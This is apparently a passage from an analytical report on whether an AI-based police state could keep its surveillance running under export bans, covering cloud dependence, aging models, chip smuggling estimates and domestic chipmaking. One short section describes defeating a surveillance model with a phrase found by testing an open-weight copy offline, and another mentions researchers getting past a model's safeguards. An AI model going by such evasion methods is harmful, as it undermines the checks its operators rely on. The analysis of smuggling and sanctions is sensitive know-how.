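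Despite its name, the ordinary version of Azure Local has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it can't, existing programs keep running, but the customer can't create new virtual machines, the software-defined computers on which cloud programs run. Only the disconnected version avoids this requirement, so a regime that bought the ordinary version would still depend on Microsoft even though the servers were in its own building.

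Microsoft's other new safeguards make it harder for the company, or a government that pressures it, to read customers' data. A European partner will monitor remote logins by Microsoft's engineers, and customers can keep their main encryption key on their own hardware. In Farrell and Newman's terms, these measures weaken the panopticon effect but not the chokepoint effect, because Microsoft could still end the contract.

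The disconnected version would go on running after a contract ended, so Nayara would have kept its email. But Microsoft would no longer supply updates, and the customer could not properly repair the software because its code is closed. Microsoft promises to support the office programs in this range until at least 2035. A regime under sanctions could not count on that promise, and would be safer with free software whose code its own engineers could change.

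### How a frozen model ages

A model's weights don't wear out, so even without updates it keeps its languages and general knowledge as long as there is hardware to run it. A speech model that gets 4 per cent of Spanish words wrong in 2026 will still get about 4 per cent wrong in 2036 if people speak in the same way and about the same things.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text up to a certain date and tested them on later text. The models' predictions got steadily worse the further the text was from their training period, and making a model larger did not fix this. New names and topics caused much of the decline.

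People who know that a machine is monitoring them also change their words on purpose. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen killings, to get past censors' lists of forbidden terms. A model that no longer receives updates might misclassify a new phrase like this as a slip of the tongue.

A regime can repair most of this by itself. Its officers could keep a list of new slang and names and have the model read it along with each transcript. They could also train the model further on recent calls. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) showed in *LoRA* how to do that by adjusting only a small set of added numbers. For GPT-3, this meant adjusting 10,000 times fewer numbers than retraining the whole model would. A few servers would be enough for a model of moderate size. Adding a new language takes more work, because a speech model learns from recordings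 with correct transcripts. The regime would have plenty of recordings, but speakers of the language, who might belong to the minority it was watching, would first have to transcribe many of them.

Missing security fixes are more dangerous. A model runs on an operating system, drivers and other programs, and attackers keep finding flaws in them. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, nearly all of which lacked the fix. A regime that lost its updates would stay exposed in the same way to every flaw discovered later.

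A regime under embargo can still get fixes for free software, since the developers publish them for anyone to download and the regime can use an ordinary internet connection abroad. It can't write its own fixes for Nvidia's closed firmware. Isolating the data centre from the internet keeps most attackers out, but the Stuxnet program, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably got into an isolated plant on a USB stick.

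A surveillance system has a weakness that isolation does not remove, because it must take in whatever the public says and does. Suppose an opponent finds a sentence that makes the model mark a conversation as harmless. He can say it at the start of every phone call. If the regime uses an open-weight model, he can download the same one and try out thousands of sentences at home, without the police seeing any of his failures. (If the regime has trained the model further, some of these tricks will fail.)

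When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained and released a filter against their technique in less than three weeks. It had specialist staff and could test the filter against many earlier attacks. The regime would need people able to do the same. It would first have to notice the problem, which is difficult when the only symptom is that fewer calls look suspicious.

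## How much gets through an export ban?

The stockpile calculations so far assume that a ban stops all new deliveries, but some goods still get through large export bans. Russian missiles still contain American microchips, and in November 2026 reporters traced a rack of Nvidia's restricted accelerators to a data centre in Shanghai.

The effect of an export ban depends on how many chips get through, what they cost and how late they arrive. If a regime gets every chip it orders but at double the price, the ban acts only as a tax. If the chips arrive two years late, a regime with a good stockpile can wait, but one without a stockpile may lose control before they come.

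### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

Russia attacked Ukraine with 549 missiles and drones on the night of 5 October 2025. According to Volodymyr Zelensky, they contained 102,785 foreign-made parts, about 100,000 of them in some 500 attack drones, or roughly 200 per drone. Zelensky has a motive to give a high number because he wants other governments to enforce their bans. His count also includes Chinese parts that no Western ban covers.

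Prices show that the bans have an effect. A Bank of Finland research institute found in 2025 that China's prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of similar goods sold to other countries rose by 9 per cent.

The KSE Institute, at the Kyiv School of Economics, reported in January 2024 that Russia had imported $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", mostly electronics that Russian weapons need, in the first ten months of 2023. That was only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. The institute also examined about 2,800 foreign components found in Russian weapons. Companies based in countries that had imposed sanctions made 95 per cent of them, and American companies alone made 72 per cent.

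If all battlefield goods had risen in price by 87 per cent, Russia's spending, which fell by a tenth, would have bought 0.90 / 1.87, or about 48 per cent, of the earlier quantity. This is a rough illustration, since the two studies cover different goods and years, but it shows how a ban that cuts the value of imports by a tenth may cut the quantity by half.

The Royal United Services Institute found at least 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian weapons and military systems in August 2022. Russia must have bought many of them before it invaded Ukraine, so the study is better evidence that Russia depends on foreign parts than that they get through export bans.

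### Iranian drones and a North Korean missile

Iran and North Korea have been under embargoes for much longer. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined Iranian drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and published its findings in November 2022. The drones contained components from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories, and American companies had made 82 per cent of those components.

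In January 2024, investigators from Conflict Armament Research took apart a North Korean ballistic missile that had hit Kharkiv, Ukraine, on 2 January. They recorded more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them linked to American companies. Date marks on the parts showed that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. The newest parts had therefore reached North Korea, gone into a missile, travelled to Russia and landed in Ukraine within about ten months of leaving the factory.

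Ten months is a short delay for one of the most heavily sanctioned countries in the world. But wreckage can't show how many missiles North Korea failed to build for lack of parts, or what it paid for the parts it got.

### How many accelerators reach China?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) forecast that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

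To get this range, the researchers modelled two smuggling routes, one with small orders and one with large ones. A computer repeatedly drew random values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of buyers and the size of each order, and added up the results. The researchers used reported cases to guide the values, but many were still guesses. As a separate check, they found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

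By the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 6 per cent of the computing capacity China acquired for inference in 2024, and 10 per cent of what it acquired for training.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer and higher estimate. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power. The paper compares chips by how much 8-bit arithmetic they can do per second. Epoch is 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

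That median combines two calculations. The first starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raises it because most smuggling probably stays hidden, to get about 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the amount each sells, which gives about 700,000.

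The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central guess is 25 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10 to 80 per cent. The second calculation doesn't use this guess, but it borrows much of its method from CNAS, so the rough agreement between Epoch and CNAS is less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be.

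In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025), the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. Epoch converts the sum into about 24,000 chips. More than half were B200s, a model Nvidia had been shipping for less than a year.

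Chinese buyers did pay more for the banned equipment. Epoch puts resale prices at up to twice what the server makers charge. In one case a seller got $103 million for equipment worth about $50 million, a mark-up of 106 per cent, and in another $230 million for equipment worth $180 million, a mark-up of 28 per cent. These mark-ups are roughly comparable to the price rise for Russia's controlled goods. But CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times article reporting that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, so the controls can't have made computing very scarce in China at that point.

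### The Megaspeed investigation

The most closely watched case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch cites a report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

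The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents visited the company with Singaporean police, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The New York Times found that large shipments to a Malaysian subsidiary still continued for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

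On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. About a week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to buy goods under American export controls. Officials will refuse these licences by default, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Tom's Hardware).

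The blacklisting took place about two years after the investigation began. The regime with 10 million people needs about 1,850 accelerators, less than 1.5 per cent of what Megaspeed imported. A customer that small could have bought all of them while officials were still asking for records.

The rack in Shanghai contained 72 Blackwell chips. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, matched the rack's serial numbers to a delivery made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* adds that, according to Chinese central bank records, companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive used up to $270 million of AI equipment as security for loans. Much of that equipment was listed at the same data centre.

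### Nvidia's reply

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, Transformer reported. By early October 2026 the company was instead telling MIT Technology Review that authorities and journalists had found an "insignificant" amount, "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already had, according to Infobae. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He added that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

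The chips named in smuggling allegations so far amount to a quarter of the AI computing power that China bought legally or made itself, not counting any smuggling that nobody has noticed. In the largest case, American prosecutors indicted several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, on charges of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China. Courts have not yet tested most such claims, and if most turned out to be false, it would be fair to call the smuggling insignificant.

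Nvidia's comparison is with China. One smuggling case that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s, which is very few for China but almost all that the imagined regime would need.

### A microcontroller and a rack of servers

The chips in Russian drones and the rack in Shanghai both got past a ban, but they are very different goods. A microcontroller, the small processor that runs a motor or a sensor, may cost a few dollars and weigh less than a gram. Distributors sell microcontrollers by the thousand for washing machines and cars. Each one usually carries only a batch code and works as soon as it is soldered to a board.

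A Blackwell rack like the one in Shanghai weighs well over a tonne, costs millions of dollars and can draw more than 100 kilowatts. It needs liquid cooling and people who know how to install it. Each chip has a serial number, so the maker can trace it if the number turns up in a document. An order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was large enough to require Nvidia staff to visit and check the installation.

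Smuggled accelerators also come without the maker's support, though a regime under embargo would have lost that anyway. Nvidia responded to the Financial Times figure by saying that building data centres from smuggled products was inefficient, both technically and financially, because it does not service them (The Standard, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*).

An older eight-chip H100 server is much easier to house than a Blackwell rack. It can use ordinary air cooling and draws at most about 10 kilowatts. The imagined regime's 230 or so servers would need less than 2.5 megawatts, plus power for cooling, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. The regime could avoid buying the most conspicuous equipment, though its server orders would still be easier to trace than an order for a box of microcontrollers.

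### How small a leak would keep the regime going?

Suppose *L* accelerators get through the ban each year and the regime loses a fraction *r* of its stock. If its minimum is *M*, it never runs short as long as

L ≥ rM

If the state needs at least 1,850 chips and loses 3 per cent of them a year, it must replace about 56 a year, or seven servers' worth. At 9 per cent it must replace 167, which is less than 2 per cent of CNAS's lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

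CNAS proposed in a 2023 study that enforcement should ideally limit smuggling into China to tens or hundreds of chips a year, because that would be far too few for a single AI laboratory. A ban that met this standard would work very well against China, but the same amount of smuggling could still supply the imagined regime with all the replacement chips it needed.

Even a leak that covers only part of the losses buys time. The stock moves gradually towards *L/r*, the size at which losses equal deliveries, and the time until it reaches the minimum is

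T = (1/r) × ln[(N₀ − L/r) / (M − L/r)]

where *N₀* is again the stock when the ban begins. If the regime starts with 3,700 chips and loses 9 per cent a year, it runs short after 7.7 years without any deliveries. With 90 chips a year it lasts 12.8 years.

Higher prices would hardly matter. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the $120 million order, replacing 167 chips a year costs about $8 million. Twice that would still be a small part of a state's budget.

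A regime that used a large model to watch all 1.2 million cameras would be in a weaker position. It would need 106,000 H100s, about a sixth of what Epoch estimates smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025, and about 3,200 replacements a year even at the low loss rate of 3 per cent. An export ban could force such a regime to watch fewer cameras long before it forced one that needed fewer chips to stop listening to phone calls.

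Drones need a steadier flow of parts, but those parts are the kind of goods that most easily get past an export ban. The imagined police fleet loses about 1,300 drones a year. If each contained 200 foreign parts, like a Russian attack drone, replacing them would take 260,000 parts a year. At the rate of the night of 5 October, Russia would use that many in two and a half nights.

### Why a small state might find buying harder

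Smugglers have advantages in China that they lack in most small states. China imports so much electronic equipment that a few extra servers attract little notice. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise openly. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, so if officials shut one down, buyers could go to another.

A small police state might have only one or two suppliers willing to take the risk, and its purchases would stand out, especially if it had no AI industry that could plausibly use them. A customs seizure would also harm it more than a large buyer. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that officials suspected of violating export controls, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At $50,000 a chip, that would be about 240 accelerators.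 Losing them would be trivial for the Chinese market, but the imagined regime would lose more than four years of replacements at the low loss rate.

Suppliers have also become more careful since the Megaspeed affair. Under the interim rule of 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send the most advanced accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to the four Asian countries. Nvidia's promised site checks and location verification could also make later diversion easier to spot. If Nvidia held back shipments to friendly countries because some buyers there might resell the chips, it would probably be at least as careful with a regime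 already under embargo.

The record of other embargoed countries only partly supports this objection. Bloomberg reported in October 2024, citing trade data, that an Indian drug company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell AI servers over five months, for about $300 million. If each server held eight accelerators, that would be almost 8,900 chips, nearly five times what the imagined regime needs. But Russia is a large economy with many trading partners. North Korea is closer to an isolated police state, but the evidence from its missile is about small, cheap components. No small, isolated country is publicly known to have bought accelerators on a comparable scale.

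Getting servers would be hardest for a ruler who had to build his whole system after the ban began. He would need 230 servers from sellers who already distrusted him, and he could not listen to the whole country until most of the servers had arrived. A ruler who already owned twice as many servers as he needed would have to buy only a few a year, and he could wait for another delivery if one failed.

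## How far could the state make its own hardware?

A ruler who could not rely on smugglers might try to make his hardware at home. The difficulty varies greatly by product. A small workshop can assemble drones from bought parts, but no country yet makes advanced chips entirely on its own machines. The table lists the steps towards self-supply from easiest to hardest. Its costs and times are rough judgements for a country that starts with little industry of each kind.

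| Step | Cost and time | Skills | Still imported | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Millions of dollars, months | Mechanics, electronics technicians | All new parts | The existing machines, for longer |
| Drone assembly | Tens of millions, 1–2 years | A few engineers, many quickly trained workers | Motors, batteries, cameras, chips | Patrol drones and simple attack drones |
| Motors and batteries | Hundreds of millions, 3–5 years | Chemical and production engineers | Magnets, refined minerals, factory machines, chips | The same drones, despite a ban on finished parts |
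| Mature chips | Billions, 5–10 years | Thousands of fab staff | Chipmaking machines, pure chemicals, silicon wafers | Motor controllers, radios, simple cameras |
| Accelerators and HBM | Tens of billions, 10 years or more | Tens of thousands of specialists | The most precise machines and their parts | Large models that read everyone's calls |
| Chipmaking machines | Hundreds of billions, 15–25 years | A national network of specialist suppliers | A few rare materials | All of the above, including new fabs |

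### Drones from Iran and Russia

Repair is easy to organise, but it only slows the decline of a fleet, so the regime also has to assemble new machines to replace its losses. Ukraine had only a handful of drone makers before 2022, but it made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, many of them in small workshops where people soldered together Chinese parts. The imagined police fleet loses about 1,300 drones a year, so a workshop that finished six each working day could replace them.

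Iran built its first reconnaissance drones during its war with Iraq in the 1980s and has kept developing drones under sanctions. Its Shahed-136 attack drone uses a copy of a German piston engine. Conflict Armament Research concluded that Iran had obtained the German technology illicitly almost 20 years earlier. A country with an ordinary car industry can learn to make such an engine, but Iran still buys the drone's electronics abroad.

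Russia moved to making its own drones faster because Iran sold it the design. At Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, workers first assembled Iranian kits, then began making the airframes themselves. CNN reported in August 2025, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, that about 90 per cent of the production stages took place in Russia by then. Output had passed 5,500 drones a month, and the cost of each had fallen from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000. The workers included young women recruited in Africa, some of whom had expected quite different jobs, so assembly evidently takes little training.

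Even so, Kupol, another Russian factory, was using Chinese engines in a similar drone. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the engines were crossing the border labelled as industrial refrigeration units.

### Motors and batteries

Small electric drones need motors and battery cells instead of piston engines. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it described as made from Ukrainian components. Ukrainian firms had wound the motors and assembled the circuit boards. Getting that far took three years of a war fought largely with drones, and Ukraine still makes neither the chips on those boards nor, on any scale, the rare-earth magnets in the motors.

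Battery cells are harder to make. A factory has to coat metal foil with very thin, even layers and seal the cells in extremely dry air. Northvolt, the Swedish company that was supposed to give Europe its own battery industry, raised some $15 billion but filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its main plant had a planned capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours a year but made about 80 megawatt-hours in 2023, half of one per cent of that.

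The imagined police fleet uses about 33,000 batteries a year. If each holds 1 kilowatt-hour, like those of DJI's Matrice 400, the fleet needs only 33 megawatt-hours of batteries a year. Northvolt failed as a supplier to carmakers, but its output in its disastrous year would have met this need more than twice over if its car cells had suited drones. A ruler who doesn't have to compete on price can make do with a factory that would bankrupt a company. He would still need refined graphite for the cells, and China processes most of the world's supply.

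### Russia's mature chips

Russia inherited a chip industry from the Soviet Union, yet its missiles depend on imported electronics. The country's largest chipmaker, Mikron, operates near Moscow and makes chips for bank cards, transport tickets and power supplies, using processes of 90 nanometres and above. (The number once measured the smallest features on a chip and is now mostly a label, but a smaller number still means a newer process.) Mikron bought its 90-nanometre process from the French-Italian company STMicroelectronics when Russia could still buy such technology.

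Designers of Russia's better processors relied on TSMC to make them, until it cut them off in 2022. One of the designers, Baikal Electronics, then tried to have its chips packaged in Russia. Packaging means fixing the bare silicon into a case with electrical contacts, and it is supposed to be one of the easier parts of chipmaking. More than half of the chips came out defective, the newspaper Vedomosti reported in 2024, and its source blamed badly adjusted equipment and inexperienced staff.

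Russia is also trying to make its own chipmaking machines. In March 2025 the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre announced it had completed a lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, developed with the Belarusian company Planar. Intel was selling processors of that generation in 1995. A 130-nanometre machine was due in 2026. According to the Russian news site CNews, the country's chip factories use about 400 types of equipment, and Russian companies could make 12 per cent of them in 2024. The government planned to spend about $2.5 billion to develop replacements for most of the rest by 2030, which is very little for such a task.

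A 350-nanometre chip can run a motor or a power supply, but it can't recognise a face. A regime could do much more with 28-nanometre chips, which Russia hopes to make by 2030. Google's first AI processor, in use from 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip and performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. About 40,000 of them would match the arithmetic speed of the imagined regime's 1,850 H100s, and would be useful for transcribing speech or comparing faces. Large language models would run much worse on them, because the Google chip read its memory about 100 times more slowly than an H100. The regime would need about 180,000 of them to match the H100s' combined memory speed.

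A modern fab for older generations of chip is expensive even with foreign help. India's Tata group is building one with the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC for about $11 billion, to process 50,000 wafers (silicon discs on which many chips are printed at once) a month at 28 nanometres and above.

China is far ahead of both countries. Its larger companies made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015 (Wang 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). But it imported 549 billion in 2024, so this growth hasn't made it self-sufficient.

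### Accelerators and memory made in China

China is the only country under chip embargoes that makes its own accelerators in quantity. SMIC, its leading contract chipmaker, prints them with older ASML machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. To get finer patterns than one exposure allows, it exposes the same layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for error.

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put it at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that all of China made fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, at 7 nanometres or better, and aimed to reach 100,000 within one or two years. Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and actual output.

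The lower figure fits better with how scarce the capacity seems to be. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing as a more immediate limit than chip design. A second Chinese company, Hua Hong, has reportedly started making 7-nanometre chips, but *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (heise online) gives its expected output as only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC processes about 1.3 million a month across old and new processes.

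The number of usable chips on a wafer depends on the yield, the share of dies that work, which SMIC does not publish. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of the Ascend chips SMIC makes for Huawei had risen from about 20 per cent to close to 40 per cent. A weaker source, a press report reposted on the SemiWiki forum as *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, gives an expected yield of about 30 per cent for SMIC's 5-nanometre chips, which were not yet in mass production.

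Simple arithmetic explains why yield is so important for accelerators. If defects fall at random with density *D*, a die of area *A* escapes them all with probability

Y = e^(−DA)

Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 per cent of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work. Each die measures 137 square millimetres, which implies about one defect per 384 square millimetres. At that density, only 18 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would work, compared with 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer Ascend 950. A standard wafer would yield about 50 good dies of the smaller size instead of 14 of the larger, which is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies. If the Financial Times figure is right, SMIC's defects are rarer than in this illustration, but smaller dies would still help.

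Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34 per cent of the market, according to IDC figures in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Nvidia held that share despite the controls and a steep fall in its sales. State media reported that Huawei's Ascend 960DT should be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (Ma, 2026, in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

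About two-thirds of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects this year can use memory made in China, though mostly the slower kind. CXMT runs three fabs, each able to process about 100,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month, and has reportedly begun trial production of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT devotes 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

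With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028. Epoch stresses that this would be roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. But it would be more than 500 times what the imagined regime needs.

Friendly countries also pay heavily for this step. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, expects to need about 5 trillion yen (more than $30 billion) to mass-produce leading-edge chips from 2027, even though it gets its process from IBM and its lithography machines from ASML, and Japan already had one of the world's best equipment industries.

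### Why a fab still needs foreign suppliers

A fab's machines go out of adjustment, wear out and need new software, and their makers do much of the servicing. A regime that owned a fab could therefore lose the use of it if those makers stopped servicing the machines.

The United States used this dependence in 2025 against companies from friendly countries. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had blanket permission to send American equipment to their plants in China. In late August and early September the Commerce Department announced that it would revoke those permissions from the end of the year. Liu reports in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* that the department intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not expansion or better technology. An analyst quoted in the piece calls applying for a licence for every adjustment and repair "cumbersome",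 and expects the plants to become steadily less competitive.

Washington could not have shut the plants without hurting its own side. The two Korean companies' plants in China made about 15 per cent of the world's NAND memory, which stores data in phones and laptops, and 10 per cent of its DRAM, the working memory in computers. At the end of December 2025 the US government gave both companies annual licences for 2026, so the plants kept running, but the companies now have to apply again every year.

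YMTC, China's main maker of NAND, got much harsher treatment. Within days of new American rules in October 2022, engineers from the American toolmakers left its plant, and in December Washington put it on the Entity List. YMTC survived, and took in $7.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. It had many engineers of its own, a stock of machines, domestic toolmakers and some foreign suppliers that kept selling to it. A small state's only fab would have almost none of these.

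A chip factory can run out of chemicals before its machines break. Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats each wafer before exposure, usually keeps for only six months to a year, so a regime can't store a decade's supply. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix, which had some of the best chip factories in the world, had to search urgently for supplies. They never had to stop production, partly because Japan kept granting some licences.

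Chinese fabs are replacing foreign tools where they can. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, reports that officials told the fabs to buy half their tools from Chinese manufacturers, but that China has not reduced its dependence on foreign firms for advanced lithography.

Even Huawei's way round the lithography controls relies on imports. The company plans to stack layers of circuits, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching its accelerators in 2030. The machines that bond the layers come largely from EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Export controls don't cover them yet, and China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent by the last quarter, according to Epoch AI.

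### The machines that make chips

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

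The prototype is only partly Chinese. The team took components from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries and used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. The prototype's weakest point is its optics, because nobody in China can match the mirrors that Carl Zeiss makes for ASML in Germany.

ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with the technology came out in 2019. If China also took 18 years to go from prototype to commercial chips, it would have them in 2043. It should be faster, since it knows the method works and can take apart some of the components.

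Experts interviewed in October 2026 were less hopeful than the people in Shenzhen and doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. The interviews were prompted by a new light source from the Shanghai company Langdao Silex, which claims 90 per cent Chinese components. Its output is just over 15 watts, whereas early versions of ASML's first volume-production series had 125 to 150 watts and were still far too weak for mass production. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the 15 watts also seem to be measured where the light originates, before the mirrors absorb most of it.

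An AI-ruled state can make accelerators without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SMIC makes 7-nanometre ones with immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. China has begun to make these machines itself. Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company, reportedly planned to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*), while ASML sells about 130 a year.

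Potkin's source expected the machines to need further testing, and analysts at JP Morgan noted that having a handful of tools is very different from having tools that work reliably over thousands of wafers. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, says in Jo's article that China announced an earlier DUV machine some years ago, and that he has never heard of a fab using it in mass production. If Aishengna's machines do work, though, the foreign hold over China's accelerator production would weaken years before China had a useful EUV machine.

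### Could advanced AI speed up the climb?

All these timetables assume that people do the engineering. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build factories and more robots, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They consider whether industry could eventually double in size every week. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* is more cautious. It uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year.

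At that speed, even a small state could in theory catch up. If making everything in the chip supply chain requires an economy as large as China's, about $20 trillion, a $250 billion economy growing at 3 per cent a year would need about 150 years to reach that size. If it doubled every year, it would need 6.3 years, and a double stock of well-kept accelerators could last that long. The example is crude, since the size of an economy is a poor guide to whether its engineers can make parts as precise as the mirrors in lithography machines.

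Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines who would gain most from such growth. In its simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, because output pays for more AI and robots, which produce more output. Starting from *Y₀*, output after *t* years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where *k* is a constant. A country with 80 times the output of another begins by growing at 80 times its rate, so the gap widens without limit. If both trade freely, they grow together as one bloc. A country that wanted to outgrow everyone else would therefore need more than half of world output before it cut the others off.

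The article addresses the objection that no country is self-sufficient, with chips as its main example. In that example, the United States has to rediscover everything ASML knows. A sudden break might cut output to a third everywhere, but an economy that doubles every year would recover in about 1.6 years. The leading country could also separate gradually and avoid the drop.

Forethought presents these ideas as speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. The argument also applies to very few rulers. A ruler who seized the leading AI country might use obedient AI systems to block the trade that spreads the country's technology. The same model predicts that an isolated small state would grow slowest of all.

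Copying could help such a state, since it's much easier to follow than to invent. Forethought thinks it unrealistic to stop other countries from getting hold of chips or robots and taking them apart. But four obstacles would remain even for a ruler with excellent AI.

**Some steps take time however clever the planner is.** Zeiss needs months to make the mirrors for an EUV machine. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait most of that time to learn whether the finished chip works. AI could choose better experiments, but it could run more of them at once only if the regime had more machines. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that even if robots' abilities jumped overnight, factories would still have to make each one from physical components.

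**Much of the knowledge isn't written down.** According to Reuters' sources, the Shenzhen prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers, whom China attracted with signing bonuses that started at $420,000. An AI model trained only on published text would lack their unwritten knowledge. The laboratory may now be recording some of it. About 100 graduates there take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. Such recordings could one day be used to train robots, but a regime without the parts or the experts couldn't make them.

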